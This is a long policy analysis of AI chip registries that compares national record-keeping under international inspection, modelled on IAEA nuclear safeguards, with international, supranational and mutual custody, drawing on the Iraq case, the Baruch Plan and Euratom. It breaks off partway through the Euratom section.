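# Who Should Hold AI Chip Registry Records: National Accounts, International Custody and Capture by the Host State

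## What a chip registry records and what custody of it means

An AI chip registry records which individual AI chips exist, what type they are, where they are, who holds them and who held them before. Policy researchers have proposed such registries since at least 2023, both to catch smuggling and to support international agreements that would limit AI development. The second use raises a problem of trust. A state that wants to break such an agreement will probably do so on its own territory, where its own companies and officials write many of the records. It is then the *host state*, meaning the state where the registered chips are located. Whether it helps to have someone other than the host state hold the records depends on what they contain and what holding them involves.

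No international chip registry appears to be in operation as of December 2026. Even for the United States alone, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a central registry as something the government could establish. A bill to require location checks on exported chips was still before Congress in mid-November, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

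### Why an agreement would count chips

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge number of simple calculations needed to train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units. Chips differ greatly in speed, so proposals measure them against one well-known model, the Nvidia H100. In the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one *H100-equivalent* is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. There is no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so the draft requires reporting for any cluster with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or roughly $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices. *OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance*, a design for a non-profit registry body, gives a practical reason to register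 a wide range of chips at the start, which is that removing a chip from a register is much easier than tracing one that was never entered.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual argument for counting hardware, which is that the most capable AI systems need a great deal of computing hardware, and hardware on that scale can be detected and measured. Unlike data sets and algorithms, which anyone can copy, chips can only be made in very advanced factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

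Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking data centres to be less reliable than tracking chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to house AI chips, and new training methods may let developers train one model across scattered sites. By contrast, fewer than 20 plants make new cutting-edge chips. Most designers of agreements seem to take a similar view. Seven of the eight detailed proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) include a registry of chip locations.

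A chip registry can help detect only some violations of an international agreement. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, name two that an agreement would have to detect, unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. A registry can help detect the data centres, but it doesn't record what the chips are computing, so detecting the training runs requires other tools. A registry would also become less useful if dangerous training came to need less hardware. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that trend continued, ordinary computers would eventually be enough for dangerous training.

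### What one entry contains

The core of a registry entry is the chip's identifier. Manufacturers already give AI chips unique numbers, which Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* describes as relatively hard to remove. But a number on a label is weak evidence, because someone may forge it or move it to another chip. Avellar and Grunewald would use serial numbers as a first screen and then confirm the result with *attestation*, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a message signed by a secret key inside it.

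The rest of the entry is recorded under that identifier. The draft treaty calls for the chip's type, location and interconnects, the links that join chips into a cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds ownership history and declared end use. The OHGOOD proposal would also require companies to name the people who control them, since a shell company could otherwise be listed in place of the true owner. A full entry has an identifier, a type, a location, a current holder, a dated list of transfers and a status, such as in storage, installed, broken or destroyed.

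Some proposals would not record individual chips. Under the Global Compute Registry in CFG's *Enhancing Global AI Governance*, anyone with a large cluster in a member state would report its location and capacity. Totals are easier to collect, but an inspector who finds 10,000 chips at a site and has only a total to compare them with cannot tell whether the same chips were in a different building last month.

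Entries for a site add up to its *book inventory*, the stock that the records imply:

book inventory = opening stock + receipts − shipments − confirmed losses and scrap

The *physical inventory* is the number of chips counted on site. Suppose a data centre began the year with 8,000 chips, received 3,000, sold 500 and scrapped 40. Its book inventory is 10,460. If inspectors count 10,200, then 260 chips are missing, and a registry kept by serial number shows which ones. US export records do not yet support this calculation for most sites. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records cover cumulative shipments, and that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

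### One chip's path through the records

A plant in Taiwan might package a chip that an American company sells and a data centre in a third country installs. Packaging joins the silicon to its memory and turns it into a working part. The manufacturer assigns the identifier and opens the entry, which the OHGOOD proposal envisages as an automatic message to the registry. Up to this point, the host state has played no part in the record. It would also struggle to create an alternative supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers it very difficult to build a secret factory for untraced "ghost chips" near the state of the art. Because so few firms make and sell these chips, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a minimal registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC,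 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

The exporter records the sale, the buyer and the destination. Several firms may do this in turn, because a chip can pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026). Much of the paperwork already exists. US exporters file shipment details electronically before departure, carriers issue waybills or bills of lading, and a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires exporters to report some licence-free sales, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

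When the chips arrive, the importer confirms receipt, which is the first entry written by someone under the host state's jurisdiction. The OHGOOD proposal makes the buyer's confirmation compulsory because a seller could otherwise keep chips and claim to have passed them on. The exporter's entry now becomes a *counterpart record*, a separate account of the same transaction by another party. If the exporter reports 1,000 chips and the importer reports 900, anyone with both records can see the discrepancy.

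The data centre operator then records the site in the registry and marks the chip as installed. A remote checker can exchange signed messages with the chip only from this point, because a chip still in its crate cannot respond. If the operator is a cloud company, the holder and the user are different parties, so OHGOOD would log rentals as well as sales, each within about seven days.

A few years later the operator sells the chip to another company in the same country. Buyer and seller each record the sale, but both now answer to the host state, and no exporter or foreign customs office has a matching document. Belfield proposes a *chain of custody*, a paper trail that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip. This gives a seller good reason to report a genuine sale, but much less protection against a false report made at the government's request.

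When a chip reaches the end of its life, its owner reports it as scrap and someone with authority closes the entry. A false report at this step is especially useful to a cheater because it removes a working chip from every later count. The draft treaty therefore counts broken and surplus chips as working until the treaty body has certified their destruction. Failure rates offer a rough check on scrap reports. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a country with 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year to breakdowns. A report of 5,000 would call for an explanation, though it could be an innocent one, such as the retirement of old models.

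Foreign firms therefore write the early entries in a chip's record, and parties inside the host state write nearly all the later ones.

### Four powers inside the word "custody"

*Custody* of the records means control of the authoritative copy, the version that counts in a dispute, including the power to add, change and close entries. It covers four powers that different bodies can hold: entering the data, storing the authoritative copy, inspecting the racks to check entries against the actual chips, and deciding when to correct or close an entry.

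Suppose a treaty moves the database to an international body abroad and changes nothing else. The host state gives up storage but still controls data entry, checking and correction. One of its ministries collects the operators' reports and sends them on, and its officials make the checks or decide which areas visitors may enter. When an operator reports 300 chips as burnt out, the ministry certifies the loss, and the international body closes 300 entries based on that certificate. If the chips are in fact running in a military building, the database wrongly lists them as destroyed.

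If the state gives up storage, its ministry can no longer rewrite last year's entries unseen, so a false statement stays on file with its date, and later evidence can contradict it. Conversely, a state could keep the database on its own servers while a foreign manufacturer opens each entry and foreign inspectors count the chips. In nuclear accounting, as OHGOOD notes, states maintain the registers themselves and share the data with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

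Four arrangements divide these powers differently. In a *national* arrangement, the host state keeps the records through a national accounting system, an authority that collects operators' reports and passes them to an international body. That body's *inspectorate* checks them on site. In a *mutual* arrangement, two states check each other, directly or through a joint agency. In a *supranational* arrangement, a common authority has legal power over companies inside its member states, so operators report to it directly rather than through their governments. In an *international* arrangement, a treaty body holds the authoritative copy and deals mainly with governments.

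| Arrangement | Enters data | Stores the authoritative copy | Checks against real chips | Corrects and closes entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | Operators, through the host state | Host state | Host state, then international inspectors | Host state |
| Mutual | Operators, through their own state | Each state for its own chips, or a joint agency | The other state or the joint agency | Each state, subject to the other's challenge, or the joint agency |
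| Supranational | Operators, directly | Common authority | Common authority's inspectors | Common authority |
| International | Operators, usually through the host state | Treaty body | Treaty body's inspectors, where the host state admits them | Treaty body, largely on the host state's reports |

The table gives typical forms, and a negotiated scheme could mix them. For example, a treaty body might take entries directly from manufacturers, which would put part of the data entry beyond the host state's control.

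### Capture, correctness and completeness

*Host-state capture* is a government's use of its control over records, officials or access to make its part of the registry misleading. The government can falsify records, for instance by reporting chips at a site they have left. It can bribe, threaten or hand-pick the people who keep or check the registry. It can also keep inspectors out of rooms where a count would not match the records. Capture differs from ordinary smuggling, in which a company hides chips from its own government, because the police and customs service that would normally work against the smuggler may instead be helping to hide the chips.

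Inspectors check a state's *declaration*, its formal report of what it holds and where, for *correctness* and *completeness*. A declaration is correct if the facts in it are true, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. A state that lists 10,000 chips at a site holding 9,000 has made an incorrect declaration. If it lists the 9,000 accurately but omits a second site, the declaration is incomplete, even though an inspector could check every line without finding an error.

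Custody mainly affects whether the registry's entries are correct. An outside keeper can preserve old entries, compare them with counterpart records and send inspectors a list of serial numbers to find. But a chip that nobody entered is missing from the authoritative copy wherever it is kept. Many chips could be missing at first, because those made before the registry existed would be entered largely through declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owning company. The researchers had attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the remaining 3.4 million or so to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. According to one estimate in Tavenner, over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

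Outside records can help with completeness when a foreign manufacturer makes the first entry. If a chip is then smuggled, its entry stays open and still names a reseller elsewhere, and investigators can ask that reseller where the chip went. This benefit depends on who entered the data, so it would be the same whether the database were kept in the manufacturer's country or at a treaty body's headquarters. It disappears for chips that the host state makes itself, because the state's own factories make the first entry. The draft treaty relies on intelligence gathering and *challenge inspections* to deal with a country that deliberately undermines its own count. These inspections are short-notice visits to suspected sites, whether or not the state has declared them.

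## National accounts checked by international inspectors: the nuclear model

The nuclear industry has the longest experience of national record-keeping under international inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation with ties to the United Nations, runs *safeguards*, a system of checks meant to show whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, counts 192 states under safeguards. Most joined the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons, which required them to accept checks on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

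Under the nuclear model, the host state keeps the accounts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies them. The terms come from a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

### From the operator's ledger to the agency's conclusion

The accounts begin at the plant. Each plant, or section of one, forms a *material balance area* small enough for staff to measure everything that enters, leaves or stays in it. The operator's accounting records list every receipt, shipment, loss and correction, so readers can calculate the book inventory for any date. Separate operating records support those figures with calibration data for tanks and instruments, sampling results and the steps staff took during a stock count. The state must arrange for operators to keep both sets of records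 for at least five years.

The national accounting system sits above the operators. Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153 requires the state to set up this system for all material under safeguards, and paragraph 32 lists what it must include. The state needs a way to measure material and estimate how inaccurate the measurements are, as well as procedures for taking a physical inventory and reviewing differences between the shipper's and receiver's figures.

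The national authority sends the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an initial report on all the state's nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It then reports each month's inventory changes within 30 days of the month's end, giving the batch, the date and the areas that sent and received the material. Within 30 days of each physical inventory, it sends a full material balance. It must also send a special report without delay if there is an unusual loss, or if containment changes unexpectedly in a way that would make it possible to remove material.

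The agency uses these reports to build what paragraph 41 calls a "unified inventory" of the state's material, and twice a year it sends the state a statement of the book inventory for each area. The agency therefore holds a second copy of the accounts outside the country, in Vienna. It also records transfers between states, so it has counterpart records for those. But for material that never crosses a border, nearly everything in the agency's copy comes from the state itself.

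Inspectors next visit the plant to check that the state's reports match the operator's records, and then that the records match the material's location, identity, quantity and composition. They may take their own measurements, test the operator's instruments and obtain duplicate samples. If the state has agreed, they also fit seals and cameras. These preserve *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken chain of evidence that lets inspectors rely on an earlier count without measuring everything again. Routine visits concentrate on agreed "strategic points" in the plant, and the state may object to individual inspectors.

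After its inspections, the agency states how much material is unaccounted for in each area and period, and how accurate that figure is. If its Board of Governors, a council of member states, finds that the agency cannot verify that no material was diverted, the Board may take the matter to the UN Security Council.

Paragraphs 7 and 31 govern how far the agency may rely on the state's work. Paragraph 31 requires the agency to make "full use" of the national system and avoid unnecessary duplication, but paragraph 7 requires verification to include the agency's own measurements and observations. A competent national authority can therefore reduce the amount of inspection but cannot replace it. The IAEA (2024) describes its conclusions as independent and based on "its own verification activities and findings".

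The agency has applied this even to countries with almost nothing to inspect. States with very little nuclear material could once sign a protocol that suspended both the duty to submit an initial report and the agency's right to verify. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 13 states still had that version of the protocol in June 2025, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them.

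### Why a balanced account can still be false

The central calculation is a single line:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

The first three terms make up the book inventory, and the last is the physical inventory. A US Department of Energy glossary distinguishes two cases. Where an area holds separate, countable items, the result should be zero, and anything else points to a problem that needs investigation. Where a plant handles powders or liquids, some discrepancy is normal because no measurement is exact and material sticks to pipes and filters.

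Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should hold 110 kg, but the government has taken 8 kg for a secret project, leaving 102 kg. Although accurate records would show 8 kg missing, the operator can hide the loss by falsifying the figure for opening stock, receipts, shipments or closing stock.

| What the operator writes | Opening stock | Receipts | Removals | Closing stock | Unaccounted for |
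|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 100 | 40 | 30 | 102 | 8 |
| Closing stock too high | 100 | 40 | 30 | 110 | 0 |
| Receipts too low | 100 | 32 | 30 | 102 | 0 |
| Removals too high | 100 | 40 | 38 | 102 | 0 |
| Opening stock too low | 92 | 40 | 30 | 102 | 0 |

All four false accounts balance. The equation tests whether the figures agree with one another, and anyone who writes all of them can make them agree. Someone else has to hold at least one of the numbers to expose the loss. An inspector who weighs the stock will find 102 kg, the supplier's books will show a delivery of 40 kg, the customer will have received only 30 kg, and the agency may have verified last year's closing stock at 100 kg. If the supplier and customer both answer to the same government and nobody checked last year's count, weighing the stock is the only independent check left.

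Inspectors seldom have time to weigh everything, so they usually remeasure a sample of items and compare the results with the operator's figures to guard against falsified accounts. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a paper from the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States, describes this method ("MUF" stands for material unaccounted for). Suppose an operator declares 110 kg in 55 cans of 2 kg each but has removed a little material from every can. An inspector picks 11 cans at random and finds them 1.6 kg short in total. The store has five times as many cans, so the estimated shortfall is 8 kg. Statisticians call this estimated discrepancy D and use it to correct the operator's own figure for missing material.

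The method gives less consistent results if the operator has emptied four cans and left the others full. A random sample of 11 would then miss all four about 40% of the time and suggest that nothing was wrong. A sample with one empty can would give an estimated loss of 10 kg. This is why falsified data make D vary more from one sample to the next, as the Los Alamos paper notes, and why inspectors must choose the cans themselves.

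### Why states chose this design around 1970

Negotiators left the bookkeeping with the states under inspection because the alternatives would have prevented a treaty, or at least kept out the countries that mattered most. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, an account by the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, reports that in 1967 Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons objected that only states like them would have to accept safeguards. These countries had growing nuclear industries, and their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would face no such duty. The United States signed its own safeguards agreement in 1977, which the State Department traces to that dispute.

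After the NPT entered into force, a committee open to all IAEA members wrote INFCIRC/153, which reflects the industrial countries' worries throughout. To protect commercial secrets, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can keep especially sensitive design drawings on its own premises for inspectors to read. The agency must also avoid hampering a country's economic development or interfering unduly in the running of its plants.

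Sovereignty was another reason to work through governments. An international agency has no police and no authority over a private company, whereas a government can use its own law to make the company keep records and admit inspectors. Working through governments also left each state in charge of its own territory, which made the agreement easier to sign.

Using national accounts was also practical. Plant operators already tracked material that was expensive and hazardous, and some governments had accounting systems, as did Euratom, the European Community's nuclear authority. With those systems as a base, operators and national officials did the daily bookkeeping at their own expense, while a small international staff sampled the results. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency is to use random sampling and concentrate on the stages where material is closest to use in a weapon.

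Similar pressures appear in the wider history of nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that negotiators worried about secrets, costs, disruption, industrial competitiveness and sovereignty, as well as whether the checks would work. A chip agreement would probably raise all the same concerns, since the companies that own large data centres closely guard their designs and their customers' data.

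### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a safeguards agreement from 1972. Its most sensitive declared material was research reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied, kept at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year, checked the fuel against the records and found none missing.

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly complete reactor at Tuwaitha. Iraq then began a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. It mainly used very large electromagnets to separate the isotopes, a 1940s technique that other countries had long since abandoned. Iraq built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, started a second at Ash Sharqat and worked on gas centrifuges elsewhere, without declaring any of it. Some of the early research took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings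 close to those that inspectors visited. Routine inspections did not cover these buildings because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

Inspectors were doing the job as the agency then understood it. A 1989 paper for the IAEA's General Conference describes the inspection goals as "mainly accountancy verification goals", which meant confirming on time that a facility's records were correct. INFCIRC/153 gave the agency a duty that covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, and a right to request special inspections. But the agency's information came mostly from the state, and nothing in Iraq's reports pointed to Tarmiya.

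Iraq's enrichment programme came to light only after a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and foreign governments supplied them with intelligence. Iraq's first declarations under the new rules still omitted the programme. In June inspectors photographed lorries carrying the separation equipment away from a site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

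Iraq later disclosed a second plan. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had started a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and build one bomb. The war halted the project, and inspectors afterwards accounted for the fuel. If the project had continued, the next inspection might well have revealed that fuel was missing, but perhaps only after Iraq had turned it into a weapon. Even an accurate and well-checked account protects material only if inspectors return before the state can use what it has taken.

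Iraq's declaration was broadly correct but badly incomplete, in the sense used above for chips. Putting the accounts in international custody would not have helped, because the agency's copy in Vienna also omitted Tarmiya.

### What the Additional Protocol added

Baker recounts that the near miss in Iraq pushed governments to strengthen the system considerably. The main result was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement whose model text the IAEA's Board approved in 1997. The IAEA reports that by June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force.

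The protocol extends reporting from nuclear material to related activities. A state must also declare its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites, certain research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. These reports make it harder for a state to lie consistently. For example, a country that makes centrifuge components but declares no enrichment plant has to explain what the components are for.

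The protocol also widened inspectors' access. Under *complementary access*, they can enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes with only two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The agency used this power 183 times in 2018, in about 6% of its 3,011 field verifications. The older agreements already allowed special inspections, but Baker observes that the protocol makes it politically much easier to investigate a suspect site.

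The agency now also works out how a particular state might get material for a bomb. Its analysts list the possible routes, including ones that use a secret plant, and estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. They give more attention to the shorter routes and to those that involve sensitive material. To look for undeclared steps, the agency combines complementary access with continuing analysis at headquarters of information that can include satellite images, trade data and tips from governments.

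This work supports what the agency calls the *broader conclusion*, a finding that all of a state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The agency had reached it for 75 states in its report on 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It was still evaluating the evidence for another 63 states with both agreements in force. Showing that a declaration is complete is evidently much harder than showing that its entries are correct.

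### The record and its costs

In known cases, inspectors have done well at declared sites but were for a long time poor at finding undeclared ones. Baker reports that the original system repeatedly missed secret facilities, although other means exposed the associated weapon programmes, or the states abandoned them, before they produced a bomb. Syria's undeclared reactor is an example of a facility that system missed. Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger system, which combines the full agreement with the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could sometimes catch an omission from the accounts themselves, as they did with North Korea's false first declaration.

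That record deserves some caution because the stronger system has faced few hard tests. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under it, and an unnoticed diversion would not appear in the record. A case at declared sites also remains open. The IAEA (2026) told its Board in June that it had lost continuity of knowledge over Iranian material, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, which it had not verified since the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites a year earlier. The agency still lacked access to key sites in late October, according to nuclear-news' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

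This fieldwork takes fairly modest resources by the standards of security policy. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained almost 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2024 its work covered more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, by the IAEA's count. The core staff is just over 275 inspectors. They and their colleagues spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, or between four and five days per verification, according to the IAEA's summary for that year.

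*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) assigns €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, 39% of the operational regular budget. That averages roughly €130,000 for each of 1,300 locations. The full cost is higher, because this figure excludes voluntary contributions and what states and operators spend on their own accounting. Member states have held the budget at the previous year's level in cash terms, while the amount of material under safeguards has reached a record.

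From rough calculations, Baker expects the direct costs of a chip inspectorate to be similar to those of nuclear safeguards or lower, provided that the rules apply only to large-scale AI development in data centres. An inspectorate that had to cover every office with a few GPUs would need far more people.

### What carries over to chips

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect: they are separate items with serial numbers. The number unaccounted for should therefore be exactly zero, and a cheater cannot pass off a loss as measurement error. Random sampling also works well. If 500 of the 10,000 chips listed at a site are missing, inspectors who ask to see 60 serial numbers chosen at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 50 are missing, they would need to ask for nearly 600 for the same chance. They would also need to confirm that the serial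 numbers belong to the chips.

INFCIRC/153 also has a useful rule for closing entries. Safeguards on used-up material end only when the agency determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted beyond use or has become practically irrecoverable. The draft AI treaty applies the same principle to broken chips.

AI chips, unlike nuclear material, leave no residue for inspectors to find after they are moved. Inspectors at nuclear sites wipe surfaces with cloths and send them to a laboratory. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* explains that a particle smaller than a speck of dust is enough for analysts to tell how far someone has enriched uranium. A data centre running AI chips draws power and gives off heat, but so do the many data centres that have none. A chip inspectorate would therefore depend more heavily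 on purchase records, intelligence and witnesses to find an undeclared site.

Chips are also easy to move. At eight chips per server, a thousand chips fill 125 servers, which a few ordinary lorries could carry away overnight without special shielding. Seals are less useful in a data centre, where staff have to open racks to replace broken parts, than in a nuclear store, where a closed container may stay shut for years.

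The most important difference between chips and nuclear material is that a stolen chip is ready to use. Someone who diverts nuclear material usually has to process it and build a weapon, and the IAEA sets the frequency of its inspections partly by how long that would take. A diverted chip can run again as soon as it has power, cooling and a network. Training a large model would still take weeks or months, which leaves some time to detect the diversion, but inspections every six months, as in Iraq, would probably be too infrequent.

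A chip treaty would need a separate rule for military use. Under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, a state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives, such as fuel for submarines. It must tell the agency how much it has withdrawn, but the agency has no right to classified information about how the material is used. If a chip treaty copied this exemption, a government could lawfully move thousands of chips into a military data centre, where inspectors could not count them or learn what they were computing.

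The states under inspection would also be different. The record of nuclear inspections comes almost entirely from countries that had promised to do without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs. An agreement on AI would have to bind the United States and China, which lead the field. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for verification between rivals of that size. Under those treaties, each side declared its own weapons and sent inspectors to count the other's.

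## Records held outside the state: international, supranational and mutual custody

In 1946, more than twenty years before INFCIRC/153, American planners considered and rejected using national accounts under international inspection to control nuclear energy. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, chaired a committee that gave the problem to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power authority. Their report, which became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous plants.

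### The 1946 case against inspecting national plants

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from the technical difficulty that making fuel for power stations involves most of the same steps as making bombs. If governments may run their own mines, reactors and enrichment plants, inspectors have to work out what each government intends to do with the product.

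The consultants also doubted that anyone could staff such a system. They cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a huge factory that enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would have to check accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank and keep track of where the country's scientists worked. The IAEA's core inspection staff worldwide is now smaller than that. Part of the gap arises because the estimate was for a system with inspection as its only protection, but the consultants probably also underrated what later inspectors could do with sampling, seals and cameras.

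The consultants also objected that good engineers would not want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith, and called the motive it offered "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Staff who did nothing but inspect would fall behind the science, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants also thought it unavoidable that host governments would sometimes threaten, bribe or coerce inspectors, or be accused of doing so.

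The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own and operate the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries could still run research reactors and, later, some power stations under licence, using fuel leased from the Authority in a form that was hard to turn into a bomb. The lease would give the Authority's engineers the right to enter these sites, partly to give technical advice, so the consultants expected them to learn more than a visiting auditor would.

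International ownership would also change what counted as evidence. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation as soon as it opened, whatever its owner said it was for. The consultants called this a "red light". Finding a mine would not prove a violation if governments were allowed to mine uranium for peaceful purposes.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report described a UN guard as little more than a token against a host state that tried to seize the Atomic Development Authority's plants. It proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain no lead over its rivals and would reveal its intentions. The plan aimed to ensure that a cheating state could divert material from a declared plant only by seizing it openly.

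### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet objections

Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a version of this scheme to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the Authority and gave it "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous activities. National atomic authorities would be subordinate to it where its work required. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He wanted speed because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

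Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and only then consider how to check compliance, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The Soviet draft would have required states to destroy existing bombs within three months. The record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) gives Gromyko's objections at length.

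One objection to the American plan was its timetable. The plan began with raw materials, so other countries would give up control of their uranium while American bomb plants kept operating. Gromyko wanted controls on mines and plants to begin together. His objection had some basis, since Acheson's committee had written that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the new agency started work.

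He also objected to the proposed owner, the Authority, which would run industrial plants on Soviet soil and decide which countries could build new ones. Moscow expected the United States to command a majority in it, and without a veto the Soviet Union could be outvoted on sanctions against itself. Another Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, warned that such a body could "very easily paralyse the development of many countries", as reported in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand.

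On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an alternative to the Baruch Plan. It provided for regular inspection of declared mines and plants, checks on stocks, and special investigations where there was reason to suspect a violation. The Americans objected because it left ownership and management in national hands. The Soviet scheme looks much more like the system the IAEA runs today than the Baruch Plan does.

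At the end of 1946, the UN commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped it. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether an international owner could have done the job. It suggests that rival powers will closely examine who controls such a body before they let it run anything on their territory.

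### Custody of material and custody of records

The Authority would have held the uranium itself, so its records would have been an owner's inventory. The equivalent for AI would be an international body that bought the chips, ran the data centres and rented out computing time. The existence of any other large cluster would then be a violation. Moving a chip registry abroad is far more modest, because the chips stay with their owners, in national buildings and under national law.

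Part of the 1946 argument also applies to a chip registry. A treaty could make it a violation to hold an unregistered AI chip, so an inspector who found a serial number missing from the registry would not have to prove what the chip was for. But registered and unregistered chips look alike and run in similar buildings, so inspectors would still have to enter the buildings and check the chips.

If a host state sends soldiers into a data centre, foreign custody of the records will give other governments a reliable count of the chips it has taken, but will not protect the chips.

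### Euratom: reports that bypass the government

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, comes closest to a working supranational system. Its members are the 27 EU states, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, runs its safeguards. Its founding treaty of 1957 resembles the American plan in making the Community the legal owner of civil plutonium and enriched uranium. But the companies that hold the material keep the right to use it, so in practice the Commission has custody only of the records.

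The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out the current rules. It came into force on 6 July 2025 and replaced a 2005 regulation that an evaluation had found was gradually becoming less effective as technology changed (European Commission, 2025). The new formats for most accounting reports apply only from October 2028.

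The duty to report falls on the operator, meaning the company or institute that runs the site:

- At least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives, the operator sends the Commission a full technical description of the site.
- Within 15 days of the end of each month, it reports every change in its inventory, and it must report even if nothing has changed.
- It takes a physical inventory every calendar year, with no more than 14 months between counts, and sends the results within 30 days.
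- For all but small quantities, it gives notice at least eight working days before packing an export and at least five before unpacking an import.
- It sends the Commission the same kind of special report on unusual losses that INFCIRC/153 requires of states.

National ministries have only a small part in this chain. For example, a national authority may file a combined report for people who hold very small amounts.

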